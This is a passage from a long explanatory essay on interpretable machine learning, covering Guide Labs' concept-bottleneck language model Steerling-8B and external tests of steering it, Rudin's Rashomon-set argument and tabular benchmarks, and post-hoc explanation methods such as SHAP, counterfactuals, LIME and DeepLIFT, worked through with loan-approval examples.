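Koh and colleagues had considered a side channel like the residual and warned that if information can bypass the concepts, changing one concept no longer clearly shows its effect on the output, because the side channel may carry the same concept. It is unclear how heavily Steerling relies on its residual. Guide Labs states in its release post, *Steerling-8B*, that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared small models trained with and without a residual, the version without it was so much less capable that they kept the residual.

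### What the concepts cost Steerling

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's 8 billion parameters. The list of concepts stays the same size however large the network is, so the layer's share shrinks as models grow. The layer made up 89% of the smallest model Guide Labs trained, which had about 10 million parameters, and the company projects that it would make up less than 1% of the largest models now in use.

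On benchmarks, Steerling came within roughly 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training. According to Guide Labs' summary, there were seven benchmarks. The comparison can't show how much of the shortfall the concepts caused, because the other models also differed in their training data and methods. More training might remove some of the shortfall, or the concepts might account for all of it.

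A cleaner test is to train the same network with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this for two types of language model, at sizes spanning a thousandfold range of computing power. One type predicts the next token, as most chatbots do. The other, which Steerling uses, fills in blanked-out tokens a block at a time. For each type, they fitted a curve showing how prediction error falls as computing power rises. They conclude that the concept layer adds a small penalty that does not grow with scale.

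Error falls faster in the models with concepts, so their curves look even more favourable, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the experiment. The smallest models consist mostly of the concept list and perform badly, which makes the later improvement look steep. Steerling did slightly worse than the curve predicted, with an error of 2.72 against a forecast of 2.61 on the scale they use. This is close for a model so much larger than the ones used to make the forecast. But the forecast was for a model with concepts, and there is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without them to show how much they affect error at that size.

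Guide Labs also reports that its models became easier to interpret as they grew. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through the concept layer. But this claim depends on measures that Guide Labs designed for its own architecture. For example, the share passing through the concept layer can rise because the unnamed concepts contribute more to predictions.

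### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model named the concepts, so some of the names might be plausible labels for meaningless clusters. Guide Labs tested this with nine annotators, who between them reviewed 100 concepts. For each concept, annotators saw the words most typical of the text carrying that label, but not the label itself. They then wrote a name and rated how clearly the words formed one idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%.

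In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and human-written names averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from neighbouring concepts scored 2.72 or lower, so the annotators were not approving every plausible name.

The names seem to be about as good as human ones when the underlying words make sense, which they often don't. But the study covers only the word lists, which came from the labelled training text and would have been the same if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling. It doesn't test whether the direction Steerling learned for "joint diseases" has much to do with joint diseases. To check that, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens each direction promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

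### Tests of Steerling by others

If the concepts drive the output, changing them should change the output in a sensible way. Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* by asking Steerling to pick out the patients who needed urgent help in 400 short medical cases. In the half that a doctor on the team wrote for the study, Steerling caught 47 emergencies and missed 85. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made Steerling miss 25 of the 47 emergencies it had caught. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts did about the same, correcting 26 misses and causing 29 new ones.

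Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, and concluded that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's internal state. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Guide Labs' 87.6%, though the two figures measure different things. With more than 33,000 named concepts, nearly all activations should be close to zero in any one sentence, and Guide Labs' figure also includes the unnamed concepts.

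The test is also harsh, because Steerling could barely do the task to begin with. Over all 400 cases it flagged 35% of the emergencies and 30% of the harmless cases, so there may have been little medical judgement for the concepts to control. The best setting switched the 20 concepts off, but most were presumably near zero already, so it's odd that 42 answers changed. Some of those changes may be due to randomness in how the model generates text. The researchers report removing that randomness for two of the other methods they compared, but not for this one.

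*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports a better result on an easier test. In several models, including Steerling, strengthening a group of concepts made the associated words more likely. For Steerling, the researchers added the concepts' directions to the early layers, whereas Basu and colleagues changed the activations in the concept layer.

Guide Labs had also found that steering didn't always work. In a late version of the model from the main training run, about a third of the concepts the company tried never became active, however strongly it steered towards them. Steering brought out the chosen concept more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text so much worse that prompting worked better overall. The company attributed this to the model never having encountered such interventions in training, and added a steering phase afterwards. The evidence so far suggests that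 Steerling's concepts can influence which words it uses, but nobody has yet shown that a person can use them to correct its mistakes, which was the bottleneck's main appeal for the radiologist.

### The part nobody reads

In every design so far, the readable part takes its input from a network that people can't readily interpret. In the knee model, a doctor can see that the grade depended on a bone spur, but not why the network marked one as present. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concept values back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Those methods can be unreliable, so the finding is less secure than it would be if someone could read the network directly. If the "bone spur" value depends on something at the edge of the film that happens to accompany bone spurs, the model can be right for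 as long as the two appear together, but fail when the hospital changes its equipment.

One reply is that a concept is easier to check than a decision. A radiologist can check an X-ray for a bone spur without knowing how the network reached its answer, and hospitals can measure how often the network is right about each concept. This works well for ten concepts that an expert can see, but less well for Steerling, where a reader would have to judge whether "joint diseases" was present to a degree of 0.3 or 0.6 at one word in a sentence.

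Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes moving the readable part out of the neural network. He argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and suggests having the language model extract items such as income and residency from a benefit claim. A separate Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities specified by experts, would then determine whether the person is eligible. This design resembles a concept bottleneck and has the same weakness. If the language model misreads the income, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly but use the wrong figure. The Bayesian network would check the answers for consistency and send contradictions back, but it would miss a plausible misreading, and Leonelli regards the translation from language into variables as unsolved.

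OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, presented in November 2025, restrict the connections inside the network itself. A weight is the number attached to one connection between two units. An ordinary transformer uses nearly every weight, so each unit depends on a great many others. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models in which almost all the weights had to be zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections. This resembles the size penalty for rule lists, but it applies to the wiring of the whole network. The researchers then took a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it, and removed everything the model didn't need for it. The remaining network was small enough to follow from input to output.

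Nobody chooses the concepts for these models in advance, so there is no list to compile and no concept label that could mask other information. But a unit may not correspond to anything people have a word for. People have to work out what each unit does after training, one task at a time, and the rest of the model remains uninterpreted in the meantime. The models also become less capable as more of their connections are removed, and the ones that people have managed to interpret are tiny compared with Steerling.

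## Whether restricting a model costs accuracy

The concept bottleneck misidentified slightly more birds than the unrestricted network, and Steerling scored somewhat lower than other models of its size. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict disappears for most tabular data with unpredictable outcomes, such as loan files.

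Restricting a model does not necessarily make it less accurate. If a large class of models includes every short rule list, the best model in that class fits the past records at least as well as the best short list. But it may fit no better, and it may do worse on new applicants because a flexible model can learn chance patterns in the past records.

The claim that no trade-off occurs in practice is much stronger. Whether it is true depends on the lender's data and on whether its analysts find the readable model that would do as well. Rudin mostly defends the weaker claim, though she also wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

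### The Rashomon set

Rudin's argument begins with something Breiman noticed, which is that very different models often make about the same number of mistakes on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set is the set of all these roughly equal models. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as

$$R(\mathcal{F}, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

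where $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, $L$ is the loss (such as the error rate), $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the lender's best model gets 20% of loans wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with an error rate of 21% or less.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only three-rule lists, the Rashomon set contains the best three-rule lists, even if they predict poorly. For Rudin's purposes, $\mathcal{F}$ must also include black boxes, and she suggests measuring the tolerance from the accuracy of boosted decision trees.

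She then argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose the lender's best model has a small wiggle in its curve for card balances. Smoothing out the wiggle changes only a few predictions, so if the tolerance is wide enough, the smoother model is also in the set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves, under stated assumptions and without first searching for one, that a simpler model exists. The proof assumes that the simpler class of models closely approximates the more complicated one.

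But "simpler" here means belonging to a smaller class of functions, and people may still be unable to follow a model that is simple in this sense. The data broker's single-feature rule was as simple as a model can be. Rudin connects simplicity to readability by arguing that a large set gives experts more models to choose from. For the same reason, she doesn't mind that decision trees are unstable, meaning that slightly different records can produce a completely different tree. If several trees are equally accurate, experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them.

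Even if an accurate, readable model exists, somebody still has to find it. Rudin reports that software can now list every good small decision tree for some data sets, which was practically impossible in 1984, when Breiman and his colleagues published their tree-building method, CART. She accepts that the search takes computing time and expertise, but thinks that using a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without first seriously trying to build a readable model. A reader could agree even while expecting half of these attempts to fail, as long as trying takes little effort.

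### Why noise matters

Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them loses her job. A model that sees only the files can't get both right. Machine-learning researchers call this noise. Semenova, Rudin and their co-authors argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noise is one cause of large Rashomon sets.

Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of records to the next, so complicated models do worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class are good, because the number of bad models grows much faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex. Rudin and colleagues, who repeat this argument in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), call that fraction the Rashomon ratio. *A Path to Simpler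 Models Starts With Noise* also proves directly that adding random noise to the features raises the ratio for ridge regression, a type of linear model.

A hypothetical example shows part of the effect. Suppose two models would get 5% and 10% of loans wrong if the loan files fully determined every outcome, but random events reverse 20% of the outcomes. The better model is then wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of loans, and the other is wrong on 26%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, while the uncertainty in the better model's error rate, measured on 1,000 loans, rises from about 0.7 points to 1.3. With a tolerance of 3 points, the noise moves the worse model into the Rashomon set.

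I think the weak point in the argument from noise is its definition of "good". A model counts as good if it does about as well as the best model in the simpler class. If every short rule list misses some interaction between features, thousands of lists could tie at 25% error while a black box gets 20%. So noise isn't enough to ensure that a simple model matches a black box. Simple models must also be able to approximate complicated ones, and that has to be checked for each data set.

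### What counts as a tie

Suppose a black box gets 72.0% of 1,000 test cases right and a readable model gets 71.5%. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.4 percentage points for each model. With a different 1,000 cases, the readable model could easily have scored higher.

Testing both models on the same cases allows a more precise comparison. Only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Say the black box alone is right on 45 cases and the readable model alone on 40. The difference of 5 cases has a standard error of about $\sqrt{85} \approx 9$ cases, or 0.9 points. The true difference could plausibly range from 1.3 points in the readable model's favour to 2.3 points against it.

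The test was too small to tell whether the restriction reduces accuracy, even though the models tied. If the models' predictions kept differing at the same rate, the lender would need nearly 14,000 test cases for a half-point gap in accuracy to be two standard errors from zero.

Who ran the test can also affect the result. Rudin says that journals often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly, creating an illusion of large differences between algorithms. Researchers who build readable models have the opposite temptation, to settle for comparing them with a weak black box.

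### The rule list and COMPAS

Rudin often cites the tie in accuracy between the CORELS rule list and COMPAS on the Florida records. The tie shows that defendants got no extra accuracy in return for COMPAS's secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, so it isn't a learned model, and it is a black box mainly because the company keeps it secret. Comparing it with CORELS therefore doesn't show how a three-rule list would do against the best black box that someone could train on the same records. On that question, Rudin cites other studies of re-arrest, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate.

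She also argues that typing errors can reduce a model's accuracy in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The rule list needs only age, sex and prior offences, so there is much less to mistype, an advantage that would not show up in a test on clean records.

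### The 70% figure

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports a study of nearly 100 data sets. On almost 70% of them, a readable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure.

The study, by INSEAD researchers and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, reports nearly the opposite. On 68.9% of its 90 data sets, the best black box did better than the best readable model, and the readable model did at least as well on the other 31%. These figures use the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The popular articles may be treating small losses as no loss, or someone may have reversed the figure.

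The size of the losses is more encouraging for Rudin, because the gap was small on most of the data sets. The black box was far better on a few, and the readable model was far better on a few others. An average would hide these large differences, and a lender can't know in advance which kind of data set it has.

The researchers counted decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions as readable if they had at most seven parts. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and any very large versions of the readable models. For each data set, the researchers picked the black box and the readable model that scored highest on the test cases. They chose from up to six black boxes but only three readable models, so the black boxes had more chances to score well by luck.

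However, the readable models in the comparison were weak. They included no additive models with curves, and the trees were built by greedy software. Rudin similarly criticizes Breiman for giving trees a B for prediction when he had tested only the trees that CART could find.

When the researchers trained a readable model on the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes, it became slightly more accurate on average, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. The accuracy gap tended to be larger where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and smaller on data sets with more noise. This fits the argument from noise, but the researchers tested many properties on only 90 data sets, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

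### Additive models against boosted trees and TabPFN

A better test would include stronger methods on both sides. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) went through 1,053 data sets that earlier researchers had used and kept only 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and anything that didn't come from a real prediction task. Their leaderboard includes the explainable boosting machine (the additive model with one curve per feature) and boosted trees. Boosted trees matter for the loan example because one boosted-tree program, XGBoost, has become a standard tool in credit scoring, according to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*.

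The newest competitors are pretrained networks such as TabPFN. Developers train such a network once, often on artificial tables. A lender then enters all its past loans and a new application, and the network produces a prediction without further training. These predictions are even harder to follow than those from thousands of trees, because each one depends on the whole table of past loans as well as the network.

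Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the full leaderboard of 99 entries. These are some of them, with the tuned and blended version wherever the table has one:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
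| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means that one method should beat the other ten times for every time it loses. By this formula, the explainable boosting machine should beat LightGBM in about 29% of comparisons, TabPFN-3.5 in about 3%, and linear models in 82%. So part of the lost accuracy that people attribute to readability is really due to using linear models. In Rudin's example, the risk of re-arrest falls as people get older and then levels off, a pattern that a curve can show but a straight line can't.

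Elo depends only on which model wins, so a model that always lost by a small margin would have a very low rating. Very roughly, the last column implies that the additive model's error is 4% higher than LightGBM's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The additive model would get about 20.9% of loans wrong if LightGBM got 20% wrong, and about 24% if Kumo-Tabular got 20% wrong. These figures are averages over tasks with different measures of error, and a few data sets with almost no noise could account for much of the difference.

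The loss in accuracy against boosted trees is small enough that many lenders might accept it. The loss against pretrained networks is harder to dismiss, and it also casts doubt on Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. The leaderboard doesn't separate noisy data sets from clean ones, so she could still be right about the noisiest. But pretrained networks now beat well-tuned boosted trees on most of the 51 data sets, which neural networks did not do when she first made her argument.

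The ranking of the top models changes quickly and depends partly on who compiles it. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, ranks TabPFN-3.5-Thinking first, while *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks LimiX-2-1016 first. Both models are pretrained networks.

A lender should still be careful about applying the ranking to its own loans. The leaderboard has no entries for CORELS, RiskSLIM or GOSDT, so it doesn't show how short rule lists, point scores or optimised trees perform. The additive model's entry blends several fitted versions, which makes it harder to read than a single version. Without tuning and blending, its rating drops to 1,192.

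TabArena also splits each data set at random, whereas a lender has to predict the behaviour of next year's applicants. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later periods and new groups. On its classification tasks, TabPFN-3.5 leads CatBoost by 208 points, which means it wins about 77% of the time, compared with 93% on TabArena. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways. BeyondArena's classification table includes no additive model, so it doesn't show how one would have performed.

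### Images and language

Rudin doesn't apply the argument from noise to images and language. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the outcome has no randomness to limit the complicated model's accuracy. She accepts that deep networks have made huge gains in these areas. INSEAD Knowledge goes further, saying a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as face recognition or text generation.

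Noise alone doesn't ensure that a simple model will be accurate enough. Predicting from an X-ray whether someone will need a new knee within five years is a very noisy problem, but a short list of rules about pixels would still do very poorly. When individual features mean nothing on their own, as with pixels, simple models can't approximate the complicated one, so the second condition fails.

For images, the restriction therefore has to go inside the network. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks she and her colleagues built them from. The concept bottleneck also lost no accuracy on the knee X-rays. So restricting an image model doesn't always make it less accurate, but there's no general reason to expect equal accuracy, and a developer would have to train both kinds of network to find out.

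### The work behind a readable model

Rudin formed her view while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using data that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. She argues that readability made the predictions more accurate in this project, because engineers could read the simpler models and comment on them. Their comments led her team to correct the data and rethink the features, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

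This is a good reason to build a readable model during development, but perhaps not to deploy one. Once the team had cleaned the data, it could have given the same improved features to a black box. Rudin says that the most accurate predictors the team found were small models with meaningful features, so a black box apparently would not have helped in this case, though it might in others.

The benchmarks leave out feature engineering. Erickson and colleagues, who did none, warn that it could change the ranking. A feature such as "repayment falls due before payday" would probably help a short rule list more than a black box, which might have found the pattern without it. But someone has to think of such features, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with the training to build readable models. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a single point score by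 hand before an algorithm helped him. A small lender may realistically have to choose between an off-the-shelf black box and a mediocre readable model.

### When half a point matters

INSEAD Knowledge mentions a readable model of loan default that was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box. Even a smaller gap can matter when a model makes many decisions. If a lender decides 200,000 applications a year, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes, some of them loans that go bad and others refusals of people who would have repaid. For a hospital reading 100,000 scans, the same loss means 500 more wrong readings, and some of those patients might die. A patient could reasonably prefer the more accurate black box, even if nobody can explain it to her.

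An article in Communications of the ACM recounts a dilemma that Cassie Kozyrkov of Google posed in 2018 about choosing between two spaceships. The first has never flown, but engineers have the exact equations for how it works. The second has flown successfully for years, but nobody knows how it flies. Many people would choose the second. The choice is less obvious if the next flight might be unlike the earlier ones.

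High test accuracy can also be misleading even if the model is later used on the same kinds of cases. In the pneumonia example, a model that had learned to treat asthma as protective would score better on test cases from the same hospital records, and a doctor who corrected it by hand would lower its measured accuracy. Some of a black box's lead on a benchmark could come from patterns like this, which a doctor would have removed if she had been able to see them, but nobody knows how much.

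Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box whenever a readable model with the same performance exists. The weaker one would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The ban would lead to arguments about what "the same performance" means, since a test on 1,000 cases can't distinguish a tie from a loss of two points. The reporting rule seems more practical to me, because the loss of accuracy varies so much between data sets. A regulator could see how much accuracy a lender would lose by switching, and the lender would have to build a readable model to measure it.

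## Explaining the outputs of a model that was not restricted

A lender may compare a readable model with its black box and decide to keep the black box. An applicant it refuses will still want to know why, and the staff can't work out the reason by reading thousands of decision trees. But they can change details in her file and run the model again as often as they like. Several of the main post-hoc methods consist of little more than this. They differ in which changes are made and how the results are summarised.

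Suppose the black box estimates these risks of default, with invented numbers:

| | Low card balances | High card balances |
|---|---|---|
| No recent missed payment | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Recent missed payment | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.30 or more. The applicant has both problems, so her risk is 0.60. A real black box may use hundreds of features, and nobody could print or read the whole table. The staff would know only the entries they had looked up.

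### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a popular version called SHAP, which calculates how much each feature moved a prediction away from some starting point. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

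The calculation starts from an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 0.10, and adds the refused applicant's problems one at a time. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and the high balances then raise it to 0.60, so the missed payment gets 0.10 and the balances get 0.40. In the opposite order, these shares are swapped. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the two, giving each feature 0.25. The starting risk and the two shares add up to her prediction, since 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.60.

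For any number of features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of features without $i$. $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, the fraction is always ½, which gives ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.25. Twenty features form about a million groups, so software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

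Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of assigning shares meets all three of their conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The user receives a list or bar chart, here with two bars of equal length.

### Why the chart misleads the applicant

The applicant wants to know whether paying down her cards would get her the loan. If she paid them down, the model would give her a risk of 0.20 and the lender would accept her. But if she used the chart in the obvious way, by subtracting the share for her balances, she would get 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 and expect another refusal.

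The attribution is arithmetically correct. Its 0.25 is the average of the 0.40 that high balances add to the risk of someone with a missed payment and the 0.10 they add for someone without one. She has a missed payment, so only the 0.40 applies to her. SHAP divided up the difference between her and a better applicant, which is not what she asked about.

The chart was at least right that lower balances would reduce her risk, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that users can't generally rely on such inferences. Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.10 for balances of 20% of the limit, 0.65 for 70% and 0.60 for 80%. Compared with someone at 20%, an applicant at 80% gets a share of +0.50 for her balances, yet paying them down to 70% would raise her risk. When the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural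 networks, a user can't be sure of doing better than chance at inferring from the shares whether to raise or lower a feature. This result applies to SHAP and any other method whose shares add up in the same way and which treats features separately when the model does.

The theorem is about the worst case over all such models, so SHAP may well show the right direction for a particular lender's model, but the applicant couldn't tell from the chart whether it did. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then querying the model about that directly.

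If a lender applied SHAP to the decision instead of the risk, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the shares still wouldn't show whether the applicant had to fix one problem or both. Each problem would get a share of 0.5 when fixing either one was enough. Each would also get 0.5 if the lender became stricter and refused anyone with a risk of 0.15 or more, although the applicant would then have to fix both.

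Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) found the same thing with real loan data in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They trained a model on records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refused applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 23%. One refused applicant could have got the loan by either borrowing less or having a higher income. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both. When the researchers allowed only those two features to vary, SHAP gave each a share of 0.5 under both thresholds. The model was a logistic regression, so this difficulty isn't limited to complicated models.

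### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000.

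To find one, a program looks for an altered file $x'$ that is as close as possible to the real file $x$ and gets the desired output $y'$:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part penalises a prediction that misses the target, and $d$ measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The program raises $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. It adjusts the data while the parameters stay fixed, which is like training in reverse. Wachter and colleagues used the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. This optimiser relies on outputs that change smoothly, so a lender that uses decision trees would need another search method.

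The loan table is small enough to try every alternative. Changing either the card balances or the missed payment alone gives 0.20. The lender can therefore answer the applicant's question by telling her that it would have accepted her if her balances had been low or if she had no missed payment, with everything else the same. She can pay down her cards, or dispute the missed payment if the bank recorded it by mistake.

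A counterfactual tells a rejected loan applicant what change would have got her the loan, but nothing about how the model works. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since she can act on the counterfactual without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal it. The drawback is that a single counterfactual may mention only something she can't change, even though changing another feature would also have got her the loan, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several.

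Several counterfactual explanations of a decision can also reveal differences that a feature attribution hides. Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for every minimal set of features that would reverse a loan refusal if each feature in the set took its average value. Two of the refused loans had the same most important features according to SHAP, but one had six such sets and the other had fifteen, with only one set in common.

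A counterfactual can also give a range, such as "any balance below 60% of your limit", so that the applicant doesn't mistake one acceptable value for the only one. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges with single values in a study of house-price estimates, and ranges seemed to help people more.

### LIME

LIME estimates which features matter most to a model's output for inputs similar to a given case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work with any model that turns an input into a score.

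The program first describes the case as a set of parts that are either present or absent, such as the words in an email. It makes thousands of variants by removing parts at random and runs the black box on each of them. Then it fits a simple model $g$ to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original:

$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

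Here $z$ is a variant, $D(x,z)$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ limits $g$ to a small number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version in which $g$ is a weighted sum and the user receives its features and weights. Explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, using 5,000 variants.

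Like the search for a small readable model, this method looks for a simple model, but it fits that model to the black box's outputs around one case instead of to real outcomes. The simple model may approximate the black box poorly elsewhere, and even nearby if the black box doesn't behave roughly like a weighted sum there.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values, the same quantities SHAP estimates, if the program weights the variants according to a particular formula. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgement, so its numbers need not add up to the prediction.

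### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the example of traceability on IBM's page, works only on neural networks and needs access to their internal values. Much like SHAP, it estimates how much each input feature moved the output from a starting point, which in DeepLIFT is the output for a reference input.

The program runs the network twice, once on the reference input and once on the real one, and records how much every unit's value differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output. At each unit, it divides the difference among the units that feed into it, so that

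$$\sum_{i} C_i = \Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the difference in the unit's value and $C_i$ is the part credited to its $i$-th input. Dividing $C_i$ by the difference in that input gives a multiplier. The program multiplies these along each path from an input to the output and adds up the paths, which gives the input's total contribution. The user receives a score for every input, often drawn as a coloured overlay on an image.

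An older approach used the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this approach fails when a unit has reached its limit. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a missed payment and 1 for high balances but can't go above 1. For an applicant with both problems, a slight change in either input makes no difference, so the gradient gives both a score of zero. DeepLIFT instead compares her with an applicant who has neither problem. The unit's value rises from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT credits each input with 0.5. But fixing only one problem wouldn't help her, because the unit's value would still be 1.

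### Similar cases and written reasons

A lender can also look for the past applicants whom the model treats as most like the current one. With a neural network, software can compare the numbers that the last layers compute for each applicant and find the past applicants whose numbers are closest. With decision trees, it can count how many trees place two applicants at the same end point. An underwriter might receive five old files, all with a missed payment and high balances, and see that three of those borrowers defaulted.

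She can use her own judgement to compare the five examples with the new file, but she can't tell from them which shared details affected the prediction. The lender could hardly show them to the applicant, either. A prototype network also displays similar examples, but it computes its score by comparing the input with them. Here the model made its prediction without such a comparison, and a separate program found the examples afterwards.

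If the model is a language model, users can ask it to explain its outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a self-explanation. The model produces it like any other text, one token at a time. When a user asks why it refused an application, its input includes the file, the refusal and the question, and it writes a likely continuation. No step measures which parts of the file affected the refusal. The explanation might clearly and correctly cite the applicant's missed payment and card balances, but the model could have written much the same paragraph if something else had decided the outcome.

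In step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can affect the decision, unlike a reason written afterwards. But an ordinary language model can also use information from the file that it never writes down, so the text isn't a bottleneck the way the ten concepts in the knee model are. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others in which such text often failed to reflect how the model had reached its answer.

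A lender can also have a language model turn SHAP's numbers into a letter. The letter would be easier to read than the chart, but it would have the same problem. It might tell the applicant that half of her extra risk came from her card balances, and she could then make the same wrong subtraction.

### Choices that change the explanation

All these methods leave some decisions to the person who sets them up. These decisions can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

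One is the reference input. The worked example started from an applicant with neither problem, but SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it starts from the average prediction. Suppose a fifth of all applicants have a missed payment, half have high balances, and the two are independent. The average risk is then 0.20, and the shares become 0.26 for the missed payment and 0.14 for the balances. If the lender compares her with a single applicant who has high balances but no missed payment, the missed payment gets 0.40 and the balances get nothing. In both cases, the starting risk and the shares add up to her risk of 0.60. But the second set of shares would lead her to think the balances didn't matter, when paying them down would get her the loan.

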